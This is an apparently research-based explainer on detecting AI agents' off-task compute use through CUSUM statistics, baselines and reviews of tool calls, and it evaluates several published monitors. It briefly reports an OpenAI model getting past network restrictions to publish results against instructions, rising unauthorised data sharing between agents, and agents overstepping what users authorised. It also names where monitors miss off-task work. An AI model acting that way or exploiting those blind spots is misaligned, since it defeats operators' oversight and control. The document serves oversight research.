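Some work falls outside the task statement but can reasonably be defended. The organisation needs to decide in advance how to treat such work, or reviewers will judge it differently.

The easiest test is whether the assigned task can be finished properly without the extra work. If it can't, the extra work is on task, even if the owner didn't foresee it. An agent that has to rebuild a fraud detector because three payment tests load it should be free to do so. The agent may need a larger budget, but exceeding the original one doesn't make the work off-task.

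Helpful side work fails this test. Suppose the agent notices that the whole test suite is slow and spends 30 GPU-hours speeding it up. Unless the owner approved it first, this work should count as off-task even though the company may benefit, because the agent judged the value of its own idea and used a budget that somebody else controls. For very small jobs, asking may take more effort than the work, so the owner can grant a fixed allowance, such as 5% of the budget, on condition that the agent reports what it did. Reviewers need the report to tell a small job from the start of a larger one.

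Subagents, which an agent creates to do parts of its task, should share their parent's purpose and budget. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-formed chain of delegation as one in which authority only narrows. They apply this to permissions, but it makes sense for computing too. If an agent with 100 GPU-hours creates ten subagents, their allowances should total no more than 100 GPU-hours. If each inherited the full amount, the ten could use 1,000 GPU-hours while each appeared to be within budget. A large number of subagents is not by itself a sign of off-task work.

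An agent may want to download a dataset or train a model that next week's assignment will need. If somebody has already approved that assignment and its statement allows an early start, the resources count toward that assignment's budget. If the agent merely expects the assignment, it should propose the work and wait. Keeping files that the current task produced anyway uses little more than storage, but those files still need an owner and an end date.

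Owners will sometimes approve side work after discovering it. Approval can settle who pays, and the GPU-hours then move from the remainder to an approved task, but the log should keep the original classification and the time of the approval. If late approval overwrote the original classification, the organisation would lose its record of how often agents start unassigned work, and the usual remainder would look smaller than it had been.

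## Setting alarms for small, lasting changes

A fixed limit on daily use is slow to catch small, lasting increases because it applies to each day separately. In the running example, an agent averages 40 GPU-hours a day with a standard deviation of 24, and the off-task job on two GPUs adds 48 GPU-hours a day, or 2 standard deviations.

How quickly an alarm can detect this job depends on how many false alarms the staff will tolerate. Suppose they accept one every ten days across the 400 agents. Each agent can then have one false alarm every 4,000 days on average. The calculations below assume that each day's use is independent of the others, that it follows a normal distribution, and that the agent's true average and standard deviation are known. None of these assumptions is quite right. For example, a normal distribution with these values would give negative use on about 5% of days.

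### A fixed daily threshold

A normally distributed value exceeds its average by more than 3.48 standard deviations about once in 4,000 times, so the daily threshold has to be 40 + 3.48 × 24, or about 124 GPU-hours. While the off-task job runs, the agent averages 88 GPU-hours a day, and a day's use has to be 1.48 standard deviations above that to reach the threshold. The chance of this is 6.9% each day, so the average wait for an alarm is about 14 days (1 / 0.069). There is a 12% chance that the job will still be undetected after 30 days.

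A smaller job that adds 12 GPU-hours a day (half a standard deviation) would take far longer to find. To trigger the alarm, a day's usage would have to be 2.98 standard deviations above the new average. The probability of that on any given day is 0.144%, so the average wait is about 690 days.

This kind of alarm is called a Shewhart chart. In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) attribute the chart's slowness to "information loss", because it ignores all earlier observations.

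### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the excess. Factories have long used it to monitor production, and ISO's *Control charts* (2021) is an international standard for setting it up. Its rule is:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − μ − K), starting from S₀ = 0

Here xₙ is the agent's use on day n, μ is its normal average, and Sₙ is the running sum after day n. K is an allowance the test subtracts each day, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold H. According to Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, the best K is half the rise the operator wants to detect. For a rise of 48 GPU-hours, K is 24, so only use above 64 GPU-hours a day (μ + K = 40 + 24) adds to the sum.

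On normal days, use averages 24 GPU-hours below that level and pulls the sum back towards zero. During the off-task job, it averages 24 above, and the sum climbs. The sum can't go below zero, so a quiet month doesn't build up credit that would hide a later job. With H at 80 GPU-hours, a week might look like this:

| Day | Off-task job running | Use | Use minus 64 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
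| 1 | No | 52 | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 71 | +7 | 7 |
| 3 | No | 30 | −34 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 95 | +31 | 31 |
| 5 | Yes | 70 | +6 | 37 |
| 6 | Yes | 104 | +40 | 77 |
| 7 | Yes | 83 | +19 | 96 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the job's fourth day, although no day came near 124 GPU-hours and day 5 used fewer than day 2. The sum was last at zero on day 3, so day 4 is the best guess for the onset. Investigators therefore know which sessions to read first.

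### Delay against false alarms

Siegmund's approximation, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use, gives the average number of days until an alarm. The rise δ, the allowance k and the threshold h are all in standard deviations, with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166:

average days to alarm = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

For the two-GPU job, k is 1 and h is 3.33 (80 GPU-hours), so b is about 4.50. On normal days δ is 0 and Δ is −1, so the formula gives (e^8.99 − 8.99 − 1) / 2, or about 4,000 days between false alarms. Once the job is running, Δ is 1, and the delay is (e^−8.99 + 8.99 − 1) / 2, or about 4 days. For the smaller job, k is 0.25 and h has to be 11.29 (271 GPU-hours) to keep false alarms at one per 4,000 days. The delay is then about 42 days.

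| Rise per day | Daily threshold | CUSUM | Off-task GPU-hours by the alarm, threshold / CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 GPU-hours | 14 days | 4 days | 690 / 190 |
| 12 GPU-hours | 690 days | 42 days | 8,300 / 500 |

Under either method, a smaller off-task job uses more GPU-hours in total before anyone learns of it, because shrinking the job lengthens the delay proportionally more than it reduces daily use.

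An operator would have to lower the daily threshold to about 100 GPU-hours for it to also catch the smaller job in 42 days on average. The 400 agents would then produce 2.6 false alarms a day.

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate for small changes, so the 42-day estimate is probably more reliable than the 4-day one. An operator who needs better figures can calculate them numerically with the free software that Knoth documents in *Statistical Process Control* (2024).

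A simpler formula shows what drives the delay:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / I

I is the information gained per observation, or how strongly an average day's data during the change favours "changed" over "unchanged". For normally distributed data it equals δ²/2, which is 2 for the two-GPU job and 0.125 for the smaller one. The natural logarithm of 4,000 is 8.3, and dividing it by I gives 4.1 days for the two-GPU job and 66 days for the smaller one.

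The simpler formula gives 66 days, well above the 42 from Siegmund's approximation, because it assumes an alarm threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) proves that this threshold always keeps false alarms at least that rare, but it can be stricter than necessary. For the smaller job, it would produce one false alarm in about 57,000 days, 14 times rarer than the staff asked for, and detection would take about three weeks longer.

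Because the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, reducing false alarms adds little delay when the change is large. Making them ten times rarer adds about 1.2 days for the two-GPU job but 18 days for the smaller one. Lowering the threshold to shorten the delays by the same amounts would make false alarms ten times more frequent, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024) warns that the wish to detect changes quickly often leads to being "trigger-happy".

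No test can do much better than CUSUM under these assumptions. Page judged CUSUM by the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detection when the change is present from the start. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews later results. In 1971 Lorden considered the worst case, in which the change begins at the least favourable moment after the least favourable earlier observations. He showed that, as false alarms become very rare, the formula above gives the shortest delay any test can achieve, and that CUSUM achieves it. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay at any false alarm rate. Both results require independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

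These statements also describe averages and worst cases, and single runs vary a lot. Xie and colleagues plot one run with a rise of only 0.1 standard deviations, too small to see by eye. CUSUM detected it after 60 observations. At half the threshold, it would have raised a false alarm long before the change. The plotted run was lucky, since Siegmund's approximation gives an average delay of about 250 observations at their original setting.

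### When the size of the change is unknown

The allowance K depends on how much an off-task job will use, which an operator doesn't know in advance. Guessing too high can delay detection much more than guessing too low. A test tuned to 12 GPU-hours a day takes about 7 days to detect the 48 GPU-hour job, 3 more than the ideal test. But a test tuned to 48 takes about 168 days to detect the 12 GPU-hour job, compared with 42 for the ideal test. Average daily use with the smaller job running is below 64 GPU-hours, the level above which this test's sum rises. The sum therefore tends to fall even while the job runs, and the alarm depends on a chance run of busy days.

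*Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when an AI agent should stop reusing stored reasoning, finds fault with an earlier proof that the detection delay becomes infinite. Siegmund's approximation also gives a finite delay, but one longer than any operator would want.

A single test should therefore be tuned to the smallest rise worth investigating, but running two tests is better. If each produces one false alarm in 8,000 days, the total false alarm rate stays roughly the same, and the detection delays are about 4.3 days for the large job and 47 days for the small one. Meta's FBDetect takes a similar approach, monitoring millions of servers for lasting rises in processor use caused by code changes (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024). On one of Meta's platforms, a fast setting looks for rises of 3% in three hours of data, while a slow one looks for rises of 0.005% in four hours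 of data and then uses six more hours to check that the rise persists.

Another approach is the generalized likelihood ratio test, which tries every possible start date and size of change and keeps the combination that fits best. Xie and colleagues note that it usually can't be calculated by updating a single running sum, so the calculation grows with the length of the record. This hardly matters for 400 agents with one figure a day, though it was once a serious drawback.

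### Bursts, weekly cycles and long projects

Real agents occasionally have days of very heavy legitimate use. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a common model for data with extreme values. If use followed this distribution, with the same average and standard deviation as before, the daily threshold of 124 GPU-hours would produce a false alarm every 219 days per agent instead of every 4,000, or nearly two a day across the 400 agents.

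A single burst can also set off a CUSUM alarm, since one day at 144 GPU-hours takes the sum from zero to its threshold of 80. One remedy is to cap how much any day can add. Another is to use each day's rank instead of its GPU-hours, so that a burst counts only as the largest day so far, however large it was. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) tested a rank-based version on normally distributed data and on this t distribution, with thresholds that give the same false alarm rate on both. Signed ranks work best when high and low days are about equally far from the centre, which is doubtful for GPU use because it can't fall below zero.

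Yoon and colleagues report that typical change-detection algorithms would have had a false positive rate of 99.7% at Meta, mostly because of passing events such as server failures, maintenance and load spikes. FBDetect checks whether a rise goes away on its own before reporting it. The same check would suit an operator looking for off-task work that lasts weeks, but it would discard a job that ran for two days and stopped.

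Weekly cycles are easier to handle. Suppose the agent averages 50 GPU-hours on weekdays and 15 on weekend days, so the overall daily average is still 40. The two-GPU job would bring an average Saturday to only 63 GPU-hours, and the CUSUM above would count that day as evidence against a change. If the monitor instead subtracts the average for that day of the week, the job puts an average Saturday 48 GPU-hours above normal, the same as any other day. Removing the weekly cycle also lowers the standard deviation from 24 to about 18, which raises the information gained per day from 2 to about 3.5.

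Long projects make changes harder to detect because consecutive days are alike. If each day's deviation has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, each day contributes only a third as much information as an independent day would. By the simpler formula, the delay for the two-GPU job triples to about 12 days. Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998. As Tartakovsky and colleagues explain, CUSUM still achieves the shortest delay in the limit of rare false alarms if it compares each day with a prediction based on earlier days. An operator who keeps using the version for independent days will get many more false alarms than planned. Applying the test to the unexplained remainder avoids much of this problem.

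### Choosing a baseline

The calculations so far assume a known normal average for each agent. A new agent has no history from which to estimate it, and a short history gives a poor estimate. After nine days, the estimated average has a standard error of 8 GPU-hours (24 / √9), so there is about a one-in-six chance that it is at least 8 too low. If it is exactly 8 too low, the test for the 12 GPU-hour job will produce a false alarm every 87 days instead of every 4,000. With 100 days of history, an estimate one standard error too low would still produce one every 830 days. Detecting small changes therefore requires a long and stable baseline, which few agents will have.

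Using ranks doesn't avoid the problem. An ordinary day has a one in 4,000 chance of being the highest of 4,000, so a daily test based on ranks would need nearly 11 years of history before it could go off at the chosen rate. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) calculates such minimum histories and finds that a CUSUM can raise an alarm with less, because several high days together can be rarer than any single one.

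The operator also has to decide whether the baseline should move. A fixed baseline comes from one reference period, so legitimate growth will keep setting off alarms until somebody resets it. A rolling baseline, such as the average of the last 30 days, adapts automatically but also absorbs off-task use. For the 12 GPU-hour job, the surplus over a rolling baseline shrinks every day and is gone after 30 days. It adds only about 48 GPU-hours to the running sum before it drops below the daily allowance, well short of the 271 GPU-hour threshold. The two-GPU job would still set off an alarm because it would reach the threshold within days.

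Slow growth is harder to detect because the baseline rises with it. If an off-task job grows by one GPU-hour a day, a 30-day rolling average stays 15.5 GPU-hours behind it. After 100 days the job uses 100 GPU-hours a day, but the monitor still measures a surplus of only 15.5. The operator can leave a gap between the periods, for instance by comparing this week with the period from 60 to 90 days ago. This makes the surplus larger, but the baseline still absorbs the off-task use later. It is safer to update the baseline only after somebody has explained the growth.

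A peer-group baseline compares an agent with similar agents, much as user-behaviour analytics compares a person with colleagues. It is available from a new agent's first day and adjusts for changes that affect the whole group. The group's median is a better reference than its average because one off-task agent barely moves it. But agents may differ from their group for good reasons, such as always having had heavier assignments, and the monitor will keep flagging them unless it also adjusts for each agent's usual distance from the group.

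A baseline built from an agent's own history cannot reveal off-task use that was present from the start. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same difficulty in monitoring long conversations with language models. Performance began to decline at the first turn, before any reference period, so the conversations that defined normal behaviour already included the decline. Comparing an agent with its peers would reveal off-task use if only a few of them were working off-task. If a quirk of training affected every copy, as could have happened with ROME, the peers would show the same off-task use, and only a comparison with the assigned work could reveal it.

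| Baseline | New agent | Legitimate growth | Slow off-task growth | Off-task use from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No alarm until the reference period ends | False alarms until someone resets it | Visible | Hidden |
| Rolling | No alarm until the window fills | Absorbed | Absorbed | Hidden |
| Peer group | Works on the first day | Absorbed if the whole group grows | Visible unless peers share it | Visible unless peers share it |

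Operators can start a new agent's CUSUM part of the way to its threshold, say at 40 GPU-hours instead of zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026), documentation for a statistics program, credits Lucas and Crosier with describing this "head start" in 1982. If the agent is working normally, the sum soon falls back to zero. If it is already running the two-GPU job, the alarm comes somewhat less than two days sooner. A head start works only if the baseline comes from another source, such as a peer group.

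### Pooling evidence

The same 48 GPU-hours a day could come from one agent or from 48 agents using one GPU-hour each, and the best level for adding up the evidence depends on which. The table gives average CUSUM detection delays, with each test tuned to the rise at its own level and allowed one false alarm in 4,000 days.

| Unit that the test monitors | One agent uses 48 | 48 agents use 1 each |
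|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately | 4 days | About 1,150 days |
| The 48 agents as a group | 100 days | 100 days |
| All 400 agents together | 450 days | 450 days |

Adding up resource use across the agents involved makes the surplus easier to detect, because the surplus grows with the number of agents while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Including uninvolved agents adds noise without adding to the surplus. But an operator can form the right group of 48 only if the records contain something those agents share, such as a credential or a parent agent. Grouping by task type would suit a fault that a particular kind of assignment triggers. The fleet total is mainly useful for detecting changes that affect every agent, such as a new model version.

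An operator can run all of these tests, since extra groups add few false alarms. Adding 30 task types and one fleet total to the 400 agents makes 431 tests, which shortens the time between false alarms from 10 days to about 9.3. At fleet level, a CUSUM on the unexplained remainder, which has a standard deviation of 20 GPU-hours, would detect either pattern in about 3 days, unless the work fitted within approved budgets, as one GPU-hour per agent easily might.

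Meta's experience supports measuring small units. Yoon and colleagues measure processor use by subroutine, a small part of a program, as well as by whole service. A rise equal to 0.005% of a service's total use is nearly invisible at the service level, but it is a 5% rise for a subroutine that accounts for 0.1% of that total. Dividing a service into k equal and independent parts makes the smallest detectable change √k times smaller, though they acknowledge that real subroutines are neither equal nor independent.

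Monitoring small units also produces its own false alarms. In Meta's evaluation, 34% of the rises at subroutine level came from programmers moving code from one subroutine to another, with no change in the total. FBDetect filters these out by checking the larger unit that contains both subroutines. Similarly, if a manager moves a project from one agent to another, the receiving agent's CUSUM will climb, but the two agents' combined resource use will stay the same.

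Adding up use across agents is a better way to detect small increases than counting alarms. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes one monitor for each hospital that uses a shared prediction model, with a joint score based on how many monitors have detected a change. This score would work well for a faulty update that strongly affects every hospital. But if 48 agents each used one extra GPU-hour, nearly every monitor would detect no change, and the score would miss the combined 48 GPU-hours.

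### Sequential monitoring of AI systems

Researchers have recently begun to apply these tests to language models and agents. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no single score suits every system, but an operator can often reduce a complicated workflow to a series of numbers over time and test that series. It recommends looking for changes in how each number depends on what came before it, because successive interactions with a model are rarely independent.

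*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that it is impractical to assume a known baseline distribution for the text that generative AI takes in and produces. Its method works like a gambler who bets repeatedly that something has changed. The odds allow no expected profit while nothing has changed, so large winnings are evidence of a change, even when the exact distribution is unknown. The method could also help detect changes in bursty GPU use, though an operator would still have to define "unchanged", for example as an average of at most 40 GPU-hours a day.

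*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) provides the most direct test on agents. Its monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step from measurements such as the tool it called and how long the call took. A CUSUM then accumulates the prediction errors. Dubey keeps a separate sum for each type of measurement and uses the highest, because averaging them would dilute a change that shows up in only one.

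Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that judged each step separately. As the theory predicts, accumulating evidence helped more when a run continued longer after a failure began. It raised the detection rate by 9 percentage points when three or fewer steps followed the onset, and by 40 points when nine or more did. That is encouraging for detecting off-task use that lasts for weeks. But Dubey had injected most of the failures, such as loops and corrupted data, into single runs, and none was a background job on a GPU. The closest category, drift away from the assigned goal, had detection rates between 66% and 86% in four of five datasets.

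The monitor also failed when Dubey moved it to another model without recalibrating it. It was barely better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports a similar problem with a CUSUM developed on one model. Within 33 turns, it detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. Its warm-up period contributed to the missed detections because the CUSUM couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and the first change came at turn 34.

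A model upgrade requires a new baseline for resource use. If the operator sets it from the upgraded agents' first weeks, it may include off-task use that the upgrade introduced. Running the old and new models side by side on the same tasks for a while would give a cleaner comparison.

Even with a sound baseline, one alarm design may not suit every agent. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale*, found that no single statistical model worked for all of Meta's services, because their outliers follow different patterns. For tests before release, Meta runs several models on each service's past data and picks the one that best avoids missed changes and false alarms. An operator of agents could choose a model the same way, but would need past cases of off-task use to count how many each model missed, and few organisations have such cases.

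## Reviewing agents' tool calls for work outside the task

A CUSUM alarm can show that an agent is using more compute than usual, but not whether the extra work belongs to its task. To find that out, a person or a language model has to review what the agent did, either in every session or only in those that set off an alarm.

### What a reviewer compares

A reviewer compares the assigned task with the sequence of tool calls and tries to infer what each call was for. In the hypothetical payments session, the agent reads the library's code, runs the 14 failing tests, edits some files and runs the tests again, all of which plainly serve the task. At 14:07 it submits a training job for two GPUs, and the reviewer has to look for a connection to the task. The job has an obvious purpose if the agent has just discovered that three of the tests load an outdated fraud detector, but it is probably off-task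 if no other call involves a model and the agent never uses the job's output.

The command that submits the job could be identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to judge it from the calls around it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a monitor built on this comparison. A language model converts the task and each step into a structured form, and the monitor estimates from the run so far whether the agent is still doing the work its user assigned. Monitors that check for broken rules can miss off-task work, because an agent can do something nobody assigned without breaking a rule.

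A successful result doesn't show that the whole session was on task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that some runs scored as solved had deleted data or corrupted systems. Similarly, all 14 payment tests could pass while the two GPUs ran something else.

### Single actions, whole sessions and several sessions

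The long-running model that led OpenAI to monitor whole sessions shows how much a reviewer can miss by judging one call at a time. In one evaluation, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions told participants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on its network access, then published the results. Many of the calls in that hour would probably have looked like ordinary troubleshooting on their own, even though together they led to something the model had been told not to do.

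OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An automated reviewer could have the same problem, or might receive only the latest part of a long trace. Zhang and colleagues therefore include the task specification in every audit.

In replays of past failures, OpenAI's session monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards, but OpenAI hasn't published its detection or false alarm rates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all work with tools in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra, at an unspecified "significant compute cost".

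*SafetyDrift* (2026) makes a similar comparison. A monitor that searched each step for keywords caught 44.7% of safety violations. A language model that judged each step without context caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it a three-step window raised detection to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%. The best monitor used a Markov model to estimate, from a run's current state, how likely the run was to end in a violation. It caught 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

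The percentages are consistent with a test of only 38 unsafe runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the Markov model and the others is too large to be chance. A few extra steps of context helped little in this test. The violations also happened at a definite step, so it was possible to measure how early each warning came, whereas sustained GPU use has no such step after the job starts.

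Reviewers can detect some off-task work only by looking across several sessions. An agent might collect data in one session, clean it in the next and train a model on it in a third, and each step could look like a small detour. Reviewers also need to compare sessions to see trends. When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from one of its training runs after the Hugging Face incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but that the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply as training went on.

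### Learning the normal order of calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that learns an agent's normal behaviour from a tool gateway's log. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up a list of symptom keywords, gets a recommended department and then fetches that department's checklist.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels by the order in which past sessions used them. If one session calls the orthopaedics tool before the psychiatry tool and another does the reverse, both tools go on the same level. A session that involves both departments can then be split into two short sequences, one for each department. A language model summarises when each sequence normally occurs, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

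A session triggers an alert if it contains a sequence of tool calls that is new to TraceAegis. If the sequence is familiar, a language model checks whether the conditions hold. An agent that sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry would trigger an alert even if it called the tools in the usual order.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchase requests, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal hospital traces and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing traces, compared with 77.7% and 75.7% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The paper reports neither a running cost nor a false alarm rate, but its precision and accuracy figures imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of normal hospital traces and 7% of normal purchasing traces.

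TraceAegis was also tested on a technology company's agent that searches for software vulnerabilities in a set order of stages. It detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that the company's testers had created.

These tests did not cover sustained resource use. Their traces averaged about 3 to 10 calls, and the agents followed fixed workflows. A software agent seldom makes the same calls in the same order twice, so a monitor that treats every new sequence as abnormal would raise far too many alerts. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario and cites another trace classifier that flagged 66.7% of benign data.

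Off-task work is also harder to catch when its tool calls follow a familiar order. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 abnormal traces with unfamiliar sequences, but only 130 of the 150 that used familiar sequences in the wrong circumstances. If an agent regularly submits approved training jobs, an off-task training job would belong to the second group.

### Using rules to choose what a model reads

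A language model can judge work that doesn't follow a fixed workflow, but having it read every call takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues use rules that need little compute to select which calls it reads. Some rules match a single call, such as a command that deletes files. Others match combinations of calls, such as an agent reading confidential data and later sending something out.

When a rule fires, the monitor holds the call while a language model reads the task, the rule and the agent's recent records. The model rates the call as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious rating or three suspicious ones, the monitor flags the run, blocks the call and terminates the agent.

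The same language model also revised the rules and the auditing instructions over five rounds. The researchers accepted a revision only if it raised this score:

J = detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost)

The final version scored 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × (15.7 / 34.3), or 0.829, on the runs used for tuning. The score gives detection and false alarms equal weight, which is reasonable here because half the runs were harmful. It would be a poor choice for an organisation with one off-task session among 10,000 a day. Raising both the detection rate and the false alarm rate by one percentage point would leave the difference between the first two terms unchanged, but would add about 100 false alerts a day and only 0.01 true ones.

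The main test replayed agents' recorded attempts at simulated office tasks, with 81 harmful and 68 harmless runs:

| What the language model read | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The detection rates probably overstate how well the method works. The auditing model's provider refused some requests because of their content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Without the refusals, detection with the tuned rules could be as low as 55.6%. The 5.9% false alarm rate is also uncertain because it represents only four of 68 runs. In a separate validation set, the tuned rules led to false alarms on 24.2% of harmless runs.

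The tested runs were also short, with about 8 audits each when the language model read every action, whereas each session in the running example has 100 tool calls. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of calls and a million tokens cost $2, reading every call in 10,000 sessions would cost about $12,000 a day. The tuned rules would reduce this to about $3,600. That may be worth paying to stop an agent from deleting a database, but the off-task job on two GPUs wastes only $144 a day.

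An operator could adapt Zhang and colleagues' design to sustained resource use, though they didn't test that either. A simple rule would select every call that can start work that outlasts the session, such as a scheduler job or a background program. If each session made two such calls, the audits would cost about $250 a day at the same assumed price. The rule would have selected the call that launched the payments agent's training job before the job started.

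### Review before an action runs

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval for actions outside it. With auto-review, a separate agent approves or refuses these actions instead of the user.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and results, and the proposed action. If the reviewer refuses the action, Codex has to find a safer approach or ask the user. The agent's current turn stops after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

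In a snapshot of use within OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. It correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an overeager agent took harmful steps. Trębacz and colleagues don't give a cost or a false alarm rate, but the reviewer refused only 0.9% of requests on real traffic, so it can't have wrongly refused more than that. Sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual review.

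The test didn't cover sustained resource use, and the design is poorly suited to detecting it. The reviewer never saw the other 9,280 actions because they stayed inside the sandbox. An agent that already has permission to use a GPU can train a model there for weeks without asking again. OpenAI's preliminary finding that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident is therefore weak evidence about off-task computing. An operator could bring some of this use under review by requiring approval for any job that would exceed the task's compute budget.

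Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar reviewer with two stages. A fast classifier errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change didn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. This is discouraging for off-task review, which depends on the same judgement about what an instruction covers. A GPU job may also not look dangerous enough for a reviewer to consider whether the user authorised it.

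Delegation makes that judgement harder. A parent agent's instruction looks to its subagent like a request from the user, so anyone who reads only the subagent's session will conclude the work was authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews the assignment when the parent hands it over. Anyone who later reviews the subagent's session should likewise compare it with the original task.

### When one session in 10,000 is off-task

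Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alerts when off-task sessions are rare. Suppose that one of the day's 10,000 sessions is off-task, and that the reviewer catches 90% of off-task sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 0.9 true alerts a day on average and about 100 false ones. In general, the share of alerts that are true is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of sessions that are off-task, d is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate. In this example the result is 0.9%, so staff would read about 112 alerts for each true one. The session-level methods above did worse in their tests, with false alarm rates between 3% and 12%. At those rates they would raise 300 to 1,200 false alerts a day.

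Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% is much lower, but it applies to single calls. At 10,000 sessions a day with 100 calls each, it would produce 4,000 wrongly blocked calls a day. Anthropic can accept this rate because a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue. A false alert about off-task work is a bigger burden because a person has to investigate it.

A second check can remove most of the false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 0.8 true alerts and 2 false ones remain each day. Staff can easily read three alerts a day, and the two checks together still catch 81% of off-task sessions.

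This calculation assumes that the second check can distinguish true alerts from false ones among those that remain. A second language model reading the same trace may make the same mistake as the first, so it would be better to use different evidence, such as the scheduler's record of what the session started or an answer from the task's owner.

The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 normal sessions, for half of the alerts to be true. Zhang and colleagues' test had 68 normal sessions, but confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 33,000 with no false alarms.

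Alerts are more informative when an operator counts them by agent. An agent that is off-task in all 25 of its daily sessions will trigger about 22 alerts a day, while an agent that stays on task will average one every four days. If staff investigate only agents with at least five alerts in a day, and false alarms are independent, they will investigate one of the 399 on-task agents about once in 18 months. In practice it will happen more often, because an agent with an unusual assignment may trigger the same false alarm in every session, but staff can deal with those alerts together because they share a cause.

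An operator may still accept a lower detection rate in return for fewer false alerts. OpenAI did so with an agent that reviews code, reasoning that people will bypass a slow or noisy system. People would probably do the same with alerts about off-task work, particularly if most of the true alerts concerned small amounts of computing.

### Reading sessions at random

Random sampling can find off-task work that no rule anticipates. Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of sessions, or about 100 a day. If an agent is off-task in all 25 of its daily sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22% a day, and the average wait until one is sampled is 4.5 days. If reviewers recognise only half of the off-task sessions they check, the daily chance of detection is 12% and the average wait is 8.5 days.

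Sampling works much less well when few sessions are off-task. If the agent is off-task in only one session a day, catching one takes 100 days on average, even if the reader recognizes every off-task session they read. Readers would also almost certainly miss a single session that starts a ten-day job, and a store that keeps only 1% of traces would almost certainly not contain it.

For jobs like this, sampling GPU-hours works better than sampling sessions. Each day, the operator picks 100 GPU-hours at random from the scheduler's records, and readers check the session that started each one. On March 4, the off-task job accounted for 48 of the pool's 16,048 GPU-hours, so a sample of 100 would have included it with a probability of 26%. At that rate, readers would take about 3.9 days on average to reach the session that started the job. Financial auditors similarly sample by value so that large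 transactions are more likely to be picked.

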